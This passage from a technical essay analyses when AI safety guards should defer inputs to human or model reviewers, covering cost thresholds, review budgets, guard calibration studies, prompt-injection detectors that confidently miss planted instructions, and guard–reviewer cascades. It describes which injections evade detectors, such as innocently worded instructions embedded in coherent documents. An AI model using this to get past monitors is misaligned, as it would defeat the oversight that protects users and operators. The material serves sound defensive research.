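- **Risk-limited:** defer as few inputs as possible while keeping the selective risk (the average loss on inputs the guard decides itself) below a chosen limit.
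- **Budget-limited:** make the selective risk as low as possible while deferring no more than a chosen share of inputs.

Reviewer capacity can set the budget. If 2,000 inputs arrive each hour and the reviewers can handle 40, the software can defer at most 2%.

Franc and colleagues proved that these two models and the cost-based one all lead to the same kind of policy. First, find the cheaper automatic decision for each input. Its expected cost is

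r(p) = the smaller of p · C_M and (1 − p) · C_B.

The guard then defers an input if r(p) is above a cut-off α and decides automatically if it is below. In the cost-based model, α is C_R. In the other two models, α depends on the chosen limit and on how the guard's inputs are distributed.

On a graph, r(p) looks like a lopsided tent. In the running example it rises steeply from 0 at p = 0 to 0.99 at p = 1/101, then falls slowly back to 0 at p = 1. A horizontal line at height α crosses the two sides at p = α/C_M and p = 1 − α/C_B, which are the limits derived above with α in place of the cost of a review. Choosing a budget or a risk limit only moves the line up or down.

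To see why a budget leads to this policy, suppose the software decides one input with an expected loss of 0.8 and defers another with an expected loss of 0.3. Swapping them uses the same number of reviews and lowers the risk by 0.5. Such swaps can be repeated until every deferred input has an expected loss at least as high as that of every input the software decides. Under a risk limit, the same swaps lower the risk, so the software can decide more inputs itself before reaching the limit. When several inputs tie exactly at α, the software may have to defer some of them at random to use the full limit.

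### The price inside a budget

Suppose the budget for the invented batch is 400 reviews and the software blocks whatever it doesn't defer. A review then saves 0.48 on an input at p = 0.02 but only 0.2 on one at p = 0.3. The software should therefore use all 400 reviews on the group at p = 0.02, whose inputs are each 98% likely to be harmless, even though the 150 inputs at p = 0.3 seem the natural place to start.

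This assumes that the software already makes the automatic decision with the lower expected cost. If it instead allows everything below 0.5, as many guards do by default, each unreviewed input has an expected cost of 30 at p = 0.3 and 2 at p = 0.02, so reviewers should start with the inputs at 0.3. Accordingly, the rule for a limited budget in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* ranks inputs by the expected cost of the decision the software would otherwise make, minus the cost of the review.

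Setting a review budget also implies a judgment about what another review is worth, even if the operator never makes the comparison. When 400 reviews are used well, one more would reduce the expected error cost by 0.98, measured in wrong blocks. If hiring another reviewer costs less than that per input, the budget is too small.

A budget doesn't remove the need to weigh misses against wrong blocks either. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested Pietraszek's budget-limited method on a dataset in which 8% of examples belonged to the class of interest. With a 30% budget and both kinds of error counted equally, the method's sensitivity (its ability to recognise that class) was 0.26. When a miss counted twice as much as a false alarm, sensitivity rose to 0.73 with the same budget.

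The paper's own method replaces the error costs with separate caps on the share of each class that the classifier may leave undecided. It reached 0.83 with both caps at 30%. Separate caps are useful if reviewers have known limits for each class, but someone still has to choose them.

Another option is to choose both limits to maximise a standard measure of accuracy. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does this with F1 under a review budget and notes that the most useful region for review need not be centred on 0.5. F1's formula gives a miss the same weight as a wrong block, so choosing limits this way treats the two errors as equally bad.

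### The price inside a risk limit

A guard can meet a seemingly strict limit on the error rate without deferring any inputs, even if it allows most harmful ones. In the invented batch, a guard that blocks only above 0.5 and defers nothing makes 75 errors on 10,000 inputs. This is within a 1% limit, but the guard allows 70 of the 115 harmful inputs. An error-rate limit counts all errors equally, which sets C_M equal to C_B.

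The limit can instead apply to the average cost of an automatic decision, with misses weighted at 100, but it is then hard to tell what review cost the limit implies. In the batch, a limit of 0.10 makes the software defer all 950 inputs at p = 0.02 and p = 0.3, which is also the right policy if a review costs anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. A limit of 0.11 lets the software block the 150 inputs at p = 0.3 and a few at p = 0.02, which makes sense only if a review costs about 0.98. Raising the limit by 0.01 can therefore imply a much higher review cost. The software can decide some inputs with expected costs far above the limit because the limit applies to the average, and the many inputs with an expected cost of 0.1 keep that average low.

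Setting a separate limit for each error makes at least part of the choice visible. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) takes this approach and observes that, without abstention, the two error rates can't in general both be made arbitrarily small. Suppose an operator wants the guard to miss at most 10% of attacks and wrongly block at most 1% of harmless inputs. No single threshold achieves this in the invented batch. Blocking from 0.02 upwards misses 7.8% of attacks but wrongly blocks 9.0% of harmless inputs, and blocking from 0.3 upwards misses 21.7% and wrongly blocks 1.1%. Deferring both middle groups meets both limits.

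*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) limits the false omission rate, which for a guard is the share of allowed inputs that are harmful. This treats misses separately from false alarms, but when attacks are rare enough, a guard that allows everything can still meet the limit. The study has no reviewer to hand inputs to, and its software blocks an input when the classification is uncertain, which is the right use of uncertainty when the deferral band is empty.

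### Reading the costs off a threshold

One might object that nobody has the numbers these calculations need. It's hard to say how many annoyed users are as bad as one leaked password, and some people would deny that the two can be compared at all. Elkan partly answers this by noting that costs needn't be money and can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, but they still have to be measured on a common scale.

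A more practical reply is that anyone who sets a threshold has already made the comparison. Without a reviewer, a threshold t is best only if

C_M / C_B = (1 − t) / t.

A threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equal, and a threshold of 0.9 treats a wrong block as nine times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.01 makes a miss 99 times as bad as a wrong block. When there is a reviewer and the limits are l and u, the ratios are

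C_M / C_B = (1 − u) / l and C_R / C_B = 1 − u.

A band from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore best if both errors are equally bad and a review is 0.4 times as bad as either. The band in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment ran from 0.3 to 0.9. With true probabilities and a perfect reviewer, that band would be best only if a miss were a third as bad as a wrong block, which few operators of a safety guard would accept. Their guard's scores may not have been true probabilities, and its second look did make errors, so the band doesn't show how bad they thought each error was. But someone who chose those limits because they looked cautious should check them.

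A person may not defend the ratio that their threshold implies. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of how probable tuberculosis must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Doctors' intuitive answers ranged from 20% to 50%, which implies that failing to treat a sick patient is one to four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Thresholds calculated from deaths and illness were 2% to 3%, which implies a ratio between 32 and 49. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to the published ones, so the gap seems to arise when they combine the risks into a threshold.

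Some of the gap may reflect values that the calculation left out. Doctors seemed to count a death caused by needless treatment as worse than one caused by withholding treatment. In one of the studies, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the intuitive figure of 52.5%. Working out the ratio that a threshold implies therefore gives people something to question, but it doesn't show whether the threshold or the ratio is wrong.

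Those who can't settle on one cost ratio can try several. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which concerns whether to keep donated kidneys in the normal order of allocation, evaluates its policies at seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9. For a guard, suppose people agree that C_B = 1 and C_R = 0.5 but put the cost of a miss anywhere from 20 to 600. The upper limit is always 0.5, and the lower limit ranges from 0.0008 to 0.025. They can agree to defer every input from 0.025 to 0.5 and argue only about those between 0.0008 and 0.025. In the invented batch, however, 9,800 of the 10,000 inputs fall in that disputed range. A miss cost of 20 would mean 150 reviews, and a miss cost of 600 would mean 9,950.

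## Whether a guard's confidence reveals its hard inputs

The limits of 0.005 and 0.5 in the running example are right only if the guard's scores are true probabilities, and real scores often aren't. The worst mistake is an attack that scores near zero, because the software then allows it without a review. The second premise of the argument for deferral is that software can recognise hard inputs before it acts on them. A deferral band recognises them only by their scores, so inaccurate scores are a problem for that premise.

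### Calibration and ranking

Formally, a classifier that predicts the label ŷ with confidence p̂ is calibrated if

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p,

where y is the true label. The confidence belongs to the predicted label, so a harm score of 0.1 means "harmless" with a confidence of 0.9.

The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

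ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of inputs in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 800 predictions have an average confidence of 0.99 and are 95% accurate, while 200 have an average confidence of 0.70 and are 80% accurate. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052, or 5.2%. The first group is overconfident and the second is underconfident, but the two gaps add up because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

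Deferral also needs good ranking, meaning that harmful inputs score higher than harmless ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

A guard can have good calibration or a high AUROC without having both. If 2% of inputs are harmful, a guard that gives every input a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A guard that gives every harmful input 0.02 and every harmless input 0.01 is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1. A developer can separate harmful from harmless inputs with the second guard by setting a threshold between its two scores, but no adjustment to the first guard's scores will separate them.

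Temperature scaling changes a two-class guard's scores but keeps the inputs in the same order. Setting its constant T to 2 replaces the odds of harm with their square root, so odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 7. The table shows the effect on three invented inputs.

| Input | Score before scaling | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attack | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| Ordinary email | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| Email that quotes an attack as a warning | 0.30 | 0.396 |

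Reviewers who start with the highest score reach the attack last, both before and after scaling. Scaling lifts the attack above the band's lower limit of 0.005, but it does the same for every harmless input that originally scored above about 0.000025. The developer could have deferred the same inputs by leaving the scores unscaled and lowering the limit to about 0.000025.

### How well calibrated guards are

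*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guards on twelve public benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On models' responses it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

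Calibration was often worse on prompts that attackers had disguised. On one such set, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the predictions were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If both figures describe the same predictions, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence. So a large calibration error can mean that a guard assigns low confidence to many correct decisions, which causes unnecessary reviews but doesn't let attacks through.

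Temperature scaling barely helped, reducing WildGuard's error on these prompts from 34.9% to 34.3%. Contextual calibration reduced it to 26.2%. This method divides the probability of each label by the probability the guard gives that label when the prompt is blank. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies every prompt's odds of harm by 199. This also leaves the order of the prompts by odds of harm unchanged. However, the method raised WildGuard's average error on the seven ordinary prompt benchmarks from 14.4% to 24.1%.

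More recent guards are still miscalibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen guards on seven datasets and found average ECEs between 8.75% and 25.77%. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest. It compares how probable a text is as an example of safe writing and of unsafe writing. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. Llama Guard 3 came second with 9.5%, but its ECE was 2.5% on one dataset and 26.6% on another, so an operator can't assume that the average will hold for their own traffic.

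These figures also depend on how researchers measure them. On ToxicChat, WildGuard's ECE was 19.8% in the study by Liu and colleagues and 8.0% in the one by Lek and colleagues. The guard and the benchmark have the same names in both studies, so the difference probably comes from details of the set-up, and the lower figure is not evidence of progress.

The 2026 comparison also shows that a guard's calibration is a poor guide to how well it ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was the best of the thirteen guards at ranking, but seven others had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). Llama Guard 3 had the second-lowest ECE and came ninth at ranking. Someone choosing a guard for a system with deferral could easily pick the wrong one by looking only at ECE.

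### Confident misses

The guards in these two studies mostly look for harmful requests and responses. Prompt injection detectors have a more specific problem, which Biswas (2026) measured in *Confidently Wrong* by looking only at the attacks the detectors missed.

Biswas tested three published detectors. For each one, Biswas chose the threshold at which it wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless prompts in a public dataset of direct injections, where the attack is the whole prompt. Biswas then froze that threshold and applied it to five test sets:

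- the direct prompts themselves
- documents that contain a scam or misinformation
- documents that contain a "hijack", such as an instruction to translate the answer or replace its words with emoji
- jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules
- harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

The table gives the miss rate on the first four sets and the wrong-block rate on the last, which contains no attacks.

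| Detector | Threshold | Direct | Scams etc. | Hijacks | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.004 | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.021 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% | 13.0% |

Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' confidence in their misses hardly changed. Biswas measures this confidence as severity, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses.

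The threshold partly explains that range. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so its severity can't be lower than 1 minus the threshold, which is 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. Biswas acknowledges this but points out that the misses had average scores well below the thresholds, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007.

To block only 1% of harmless direct prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 needed a threshold of just 0.004. But 53% of the direct attacks also scored below 0.004, so the detector was confidently missing about half of them even before Biswas changed the type of input.

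Many of the attacks that the detectors missed were successful. Biswas gave two small language models the documents with planted instructions and asked for summaries. The models followed 41% and 43% of the instructions, and they followed those the detectors had missed about as often as those the detectors had caught. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed more than half of the successful attacks.

A further experiment suggests why the scores were so low. When Biswas placed harmlessly worded instructions in ordinary documents, ProtectAI-v2's average score for them fell from 0.523 to 0.070. With 600 characters of surrounding text, the score was 0.007 if the text was a coherent document and 0.600 if it was meaningless padding, so length wasn't the cause. The larger Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero with or without a document around them.

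Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to an instruction's topic and are largely unaffected by whether somebody planted it. If so, a planted instruction that sounds innocent should not make them uncertain. The evidence comes only from one collection of emails and tables, with every instruction at the end of the document.

### How a low calibration error can hide confident misses

A guard can have a calibration error close to zero even when every attack it misses scores near zero. Calibration error here means the gap between the average harm score in each bin and the share of inputs in that bin that are attacks. Biswas calls it pooled because it covers attacks and harmless inputs together. Suppose there are N inputs, including m missed attacks that each score at most ε, a very small number.

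1. Each missed attack has 1 − p of at least 1 − ε, so the severity is at least 1 − ε. Harmless inputs play no part in this average.
2. Now imagine relabelling the missed attacks as harmless. In a bin with n_b inputs and m_b missed attacks, the share of attacks falls by m_b/n_b and the average score stays the same. The gap in that bin therefore changes by at most m_b/n_b.
3. The bin has a weight of n_b/N, so its contribution to the calibration error changes by at most m_b/N. Over all bins, the change is at most m/N.
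4. If m stays fixed while more and more correctly scored harmless inputs arrive, m/N approaches zero. The severity remains at least 1 − ε.

When attacks are rare, counting every confident miss as a harmless input would barely change a guard's calibration error. In an extreme case, a guard receives 10,000 inputs, 10 of which are attacks, and gives every input a score of 0.001. The average score equals the share of attacks, so the pooled calibration error is zero, even though the guard misses all 10 attacks at any threshold above 0.001.

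Biswas found a real example in the documents containing scams and misinformation. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a pooled error of 0.062 on this set, which would look good in an audit, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. That error is the average distance between an attack's score and 1, so the attacks scored only 0.093 on average.

The low pooled error is weak evidence of the detector's quality, because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks. A program that gave every input a score of zero would have had a pooled error of 0.072.

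The high figure is also easy to misread. In the extreme case above, the error on attacks alone is 0.999 even though the guard is perfectly calibrated. This error measures how low the attacks score, which depends on how rare they are and how hard they are to distinguish from other inputs. It doesn't measure how many get through. With a threshold of 0.004, the detector caught 78% of the attacks in this set despite their low scores.

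### What a deferral band catches

A deferral band catches only errors whose scores fall inside it. The running band starts at 0.005, but every attack that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed scored below 0.004. Software that applied the band to this detector's scores would allow all 104 missed hijacks and all 140 missed direct attacks without review.

The published averages don't show how many of ProtectAI-v2's missed hijacks the software would defer. Those hijacks had an average score of 0.007, which is above the limit. If they all scored 0.007, the software would defer every one. But if 80% scored 0.002 and the rest scored 0.027, the average would be the same and the software would defer only a fifth of them.

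The same caution applies to the attacks that Lan and colleagues' detector missed, which had an average score of 0.011. If 98% of them scored 0.001 and 2% scored just under 0.5, the average would still be 0.011, and the band would catch only that 2%.

An operator could lower the limit, but this also sends more harmless inputs to review. In the hijack test, 104 attacks and about 665 harmless documents scored below 0.004 on the larger Prompt Guard 2. About 14% of this group were attacks, so the running costs favor reviewing the whole group if the software can't tell the attacks from the harmless documents.

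The test set contained far more attacks than ordinary traffic does, though. If one input in a thousand were a hijack, attacks would make up 0.08% of the low-scoring group, and allowing the whole group would minimize expected loss. Reviewing the group becomes worthwhile once hijacks exceed about one input in 160. A near-zero score can therefore be roughly correct as a probability without helping to find attacks.

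Whether a lower limit would help depends on whether the detector scores hijacks higher than harmless documents. On hijacks, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.625. ProtectAI-v2 had 0.424, which is worse than chance, so sorting the review queue by its score would tend to put harmless documents first. Biswas also chose new thresholds using the harmless documents, again allowing 1% of them to be wrongly blocked. The three detectors then missed 96% to 100% of the hijacks.

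A fourth detector's failure would be easier to fix. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, whether each input contained an injection and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. With its threshold frozen like the others, the detector missed 80.5% of the hijacks, with a severity of 1.000. But its AUROC was 0.909, and it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Most of the attacks it missed probably scored higher than most harmless documents, even though all these scores were tiny. A much lower threshold for review could catch many of the missed attacks without sending everything else to review.

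Biswas predicts that "abstention helps least exactly where it is needed most" but didn't test any form of deferral. The prediction is convincing for the three purpose-built detectors on hijacks, because their scores rank those attacks poorly. It is less convincing for the language model, whose scores are extreme but still well ordered.

### Signals other than the score

Software could also use something other than the guard's score to decide what to defer. But among the inputs a guard would allow, its errors are the attacks, so finding those errors means telling attacks from harmless inputs, which is the task the guard has just failed at. A second signal therefore helps only if it contains information that the score lacks.

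An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily hard for a guard. Biswas trained a classifier to tell the direct attacks from the attacks in each of the other sets, and it separated them almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.99 and 1.00. By this measure, jailbreaks were as unfamiliar as hijacks. Deferring every unfamiliar input would send all the jailbreaks to review, although the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed only 1% of them.

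In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) object more generally that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a classifier's errors on familiar ones. They argue that a system meant to avoid errors should look for probable errors directly.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, do this with a likelihood ratio,

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

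where p_c(x) is how common inputs like x are among those that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) is how common they are among those it gets wrong. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows why this is a good signal. Of all the rules that needlessly defer a given share of the correct decisions, the one that defers the inputs with the lowest ratios lets the fewest errors through.

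Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it from labelled training examples. One of their methods measures how close an input is to examples the classifier got right and to examples it got wrong. An input near many past errors gets a low value.

The table shows how well several signals ranked errors ahead of correct decisions, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is no better than random. The image figures are averages over seven test sets, and the review figures come from a shifted set of Amazon product reviews.

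| Signal | Images | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.387 | 0.401 |
| Gap between the two highest raw outputs | 0.200 | 0.410 |
| Distance from training examples | 0.474 | 0.711 |
| Distance from right and wrong examples compared | 0.225 | 0.412 |
| Best combination | 0.163 | 0.387 |

Distance from the training examples, a measure of unfamiliarity, did worse on its own than ordinary confidence on both images and text. The likelihood ratio did much better on images, but on text even the best combination was only slightly better than the classifier's own probability.

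A guard that only separates harmful from harmless inputs can't get the large gain in the second row. Liang and colleagues proposed the signal behind that gain for classifiers with many classes, and with two classes it ranks inputs in the same order as the probability does. The fairer comparison for a guard is between 0.200 and 0.163 on images and between 0.401 and 0.387 on reviews. Heng and Soh didn't test guards, and their method needs examples of past errors, which a new kind of attack may not resemble.

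Disagreement between guards may also signal a hard input. Averaging five networks helped most in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, and other versions of Ferrao and colleagues' guard corrected many of the first version's errors. But versions can also disagree when the first is right, and each of those cases would require a review.

Biswas's counts limit how many missed hijacks disagreement between detectors could reveal. If software used the larger Prompt Guard 2 and deferred any input that it allowed but ProtectAI-v2 blocked, the software would defer at most 46 of the 104 hijacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed, because ProtectAI-v2 caught only 46 of all 150. Adding the smaller Prompt Guard 2, which caught only 5, would still leave at least 53 hijacks that all three detectors allowed.

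The rule would also send at least 25% of the harmless documents to review, because ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of them and the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5%. Given the running costs and a perfect reviewer, these reviews could be worthwhile only if more than about one input in 240 were a hijack.

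## Handing hard inputs to a stronger model

Finding the hard inputs is useful only if the reviewer decides them better than the guard would, which is the fourth premise of the argument for deferral. The limits of 0.005 and 0.5 apply to a reviewer who never errs. A stronger language model does err, and even a modest miss rate removes most of the deferral band.

### The band when the reviewer errs

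Suppose the reviewer misses a share m of the harmful inputs it receives and wrongly blocks a share b of the harmless ones. Allowing and blocking an input cost the same as before, but reviewing one with harm probability p now has an expected cost of

C_R + p · m · C_M + (1 − p) · b · C_B.

Setting the cost of a review equal to the cost of allowing, and then to the cost of blocking, gives the new limits. The software should allow the input if

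p < (C_R + b · C_B) / ((1 − m) · C_M + b · C_B),

block it if

p > ((1 − b) · C_B − C_R) / ((1 − b) · C_B + m · C_M),

and defer it in between. The table applies these formulas to the running costs of 100 for a miss, 1 for a wrong block and 0.5 for a review.

| Reviewer's miss rate (m) | Reviewer's wrong-block rate (b) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0055 | 0.47 |
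| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0061 | 0.041 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0079 | 0.015 |

The upper limit, above which blocking is better than review, falls so far because blocking never lets an attack through. At p = 0.3, blocking has an expected cost of 0.7, since 70% of inputs are harmless and each wrong block costs 1. If the reviewer misses 10% of attacks, it lets an attack through on 3% of these inputs. At 100 per missed attack, that adds an expected cost of 3, and the fee and the reviewer's own wrong blocks bring the total to 3.5. Review's only advantage over blocking is that it prevents some wrong blocks, so even if reviews were free, the upper limit would be 0.087.

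The lower limit barely moves because inputs near it would otherwise be allowed, and every attack among them would be missed. A reviewer that catches 90% of those attacks is almost as useful as one that catches them all.

Raising C_M lowers both limits of the band if the reviewer makes mistakes, but only the lower limit if the reviewer is perfect. If C_M is 1,000 and m is 0.1, the band runs from about 0.0006 to 0.0045, so the software should block an input that is 99% likely to be harmless.

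In the invented batch of 10,000 inputs, with m = 0.1 and b = 0.05, keeping the old band is worse than having no reviewer. Deferring everything from 0.005 to 0.5 gives a total loss of 2,034, compared with 1,794 for the single threshold without reviews. Lowering the upper limit to 0.041 reduces the loss to 1,609, because the software then blocks the 150 inputs at p = 0.3 instead of deferring them.

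Some reviewers aren't worth consulting about any input. Review helps most at the value of p where allowing and blocking cost the same, and comparing the costs there shows that a band exists only if

C_R < (1 − m − b) · C_M · C_B / (C_M + C_B).

This is the bound for a perfect reviewer multiplied by 1 − m − b. With the running costs, m + b must be less than about 0.495. So a reviewer that never misses an attack but blocks half of the harmless inputs fails the test.

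These formulas need the reviewer's error rates on deferred inputs, which may be much higher than its rates on a benchmark. They also assume that m and b are the same throughout the band.

### Errors that guard and reviewer share

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, write the accuracy of a cascade as

A₁ + e · Δ,

where A₁ is the guard's accuracy on its own, e is the share of inputs deferred, and Δ is the reviewer's accuracy on the deferred inputs minus the guard's. An input that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to Δ. The cascade gains only where the reviewer is right and the guard wrong, and it loses where the guard alone is right.

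The reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't determine Δ. Suppose software defers 100 of 1,000 inputs, and the guard is wrong on 30 of those 100. The reviewer would be wrong on 50 of all 1,000. If its errors are spread evenly, it gets 5 of the deferred inputs wrong, and deferral removes 25 errors. If it is wrong on the same 30 deferred inputs as the guard, deferral removes none. This is also true when some errors matter more than others, because deferral prevents a miss only when the reviewer blocks an attack that the guard would have allowed.

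Some evidence suggests that guards and reviewers of different kinds make different errors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a probe as the guard, to detect conversations in which a language model's output could lead to serious harm. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. A separate language model reviewed the conversations the probe was unsure about. The pair did better than the probe alone, even with reviewers that did worse than the probe on their own, which is possible only if their errors differ. With the strongest reviewer, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, the pair used less compute than running the reviewer on everything but was no more accurate.

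*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared how different classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts. Two separately trained language models ranked the attempts more similarly to each other than a probe and one of the language models did. Combining the probe with one of the language models also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. So a reviewer that works differently from the guard may be a better choice than a larger version of the guard.

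Inexpensive reviewers can share a guard's worst errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of the most confident errors made by Jev, the commercial decision model. The paper's own experiment had a better result, though it tested judgments of quality rather than safety. Jev chose the better of two answers and passed uncertain pairs to the reasoning model GPT-6. With limits fixed in advance, Jev handed over 31% of 1,610 pairs, and the two models together were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone.

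Rafe and Das's identity shows that a cascade can be more accurate than its own reviewer only if the guard is more accurate than the reviewer on the inputs the guard keeps. In a larger set of judgments where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%.

### Predicting the value of a review

Inputs with the same harm probability can need different treatment. Suppose two inputs both have p = 0.03, and the reviewer misses 1% of attacks like the first but 40% of attacks like the second. With b = 0.05, the expected loss from review is 0.58 for the first input and 1.75 for the second, while the expected loss from blocking is 0.97 for either. The software should send the first to the reviewer and block the second, but a rule based on the guard's score can't separate them.

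Methods for learning to defer address this by training a classifier together with a rule for handing cases to an expert, so the rule can take the expert's strengths into account. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, apply the idea to an existing guard. They define the delegation value of an input x with true label y as

v(x, y) = P_reviewer(y | x) − P_guard(y | x),

which is the probability the reviewer gives the correct label minus the probability the guard gives it. If the guard gives the correct label 0.2 and the reviewer gives it 0.9, the value is 0.7. A negative value means that replacing the guard's score with the reviewer's would make the answer worse.

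When an input arrives, y is unknown, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict v from the same activations the guard uses. They train it on labelled examples that both the guard and the reviewer have scored. The software defers an input if its predicted v is above a threshold. They set this threshold with a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test, so that the share of inputs deferred stays within a budget.

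They compared this with the method of McKenzie and colleagues, which takes a batch of inputs and defers those whose guard scores are closest to the batch's median. In one example where that method went wrong, the guard had correctly rated a radiology report on an injured wrist as low-stakes, with a score of 0.051. By this measure, the report was the 24th most uncertain of 128 inputs, and the budget allowed about 25 reviews, so the method deferred it. The reviewer then wrongly rated it high-stakes with near certainty. The new probe predicted a value of −0.66, so the software would have kept the guard's answer.

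In the other example, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the guard confidently but wrongly rated the conversation low-stakes. The conversation ranked only 100th by uncertainty, so the median rule did not defer it. The value rule did, and the reviewer corrected the error.

Pona and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. With a strong reviewer (a 27-billion-parameter model) and a budget of 35%, its accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than the median rule's, and its AUROC was 4.0 points higher. With a weak reviewer that was worse than the guard on average, the gains were 6.6 points in accuracy and 4.4 in AUROC.

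The weak reviewer's average delegation value was negative on all four datasets, but the method still found groups of inputs in each dataset where the reviewer's answers were better than the guard's on average. When the budget allowed 80% of inputs to go to review, the method sent only about 35%, while the median rule sent the full 80%.

The method has limits as a safety measure. Pona and colleagues optimised accuracy and AUROC, which treat misses and false alarms alike. If misses are worse, a guard would have to multiply v by C_M for harmful inputs and by C_B for harmless ones, and subtract the cost of the review. Pona and colleagues also trained and tested the second probe on the same four datasets. A new kind of attack could cause both probes to fail, since they read the same activations.

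### Two cascades that defer little

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a probe that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The software accepts the probe's verdict if its score is below a lower limit or above an upper one. It passes everything in between to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt to classify the request. Kramár and colleagues let the two limits vary independently because a band symmetric around the probe's threshold gives worse results.

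Deferring about 8% of inputs produced a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Deferring more than the best share raised the error again.

| Test set | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | Wrong blocks | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless conversations about security | Wrong blocks | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
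| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash is better overall but worse on two of these sets, so sending it every input would replace some correct verdicts with wrong ones. Δ measures this loss when the software defers inputs the guard handles better.

The saving in compute is clearer than the gain in accuracy. One version of the cascade had a lower error than Flash with about a fiftieth of the compute, but the confidence intervals of most settings overlap. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best setting using the test results, which tends to overstate its performance.

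Their weights roughly match the running costs, although they look like the reverse. The weights are 50 for the wrong-block rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate on attacks, and 2 for the wrong-block rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. These weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are ordinary, missing the attack raises the miss rate by 100 percentage points, while one wrong block raises the wrong-block rate by about 0.1 points. Weights of 5 and 50 then make the miss about 100 times as bad as the wrong block, as in the running costs. The comparison is rough because the study uses several test sets of each kind.

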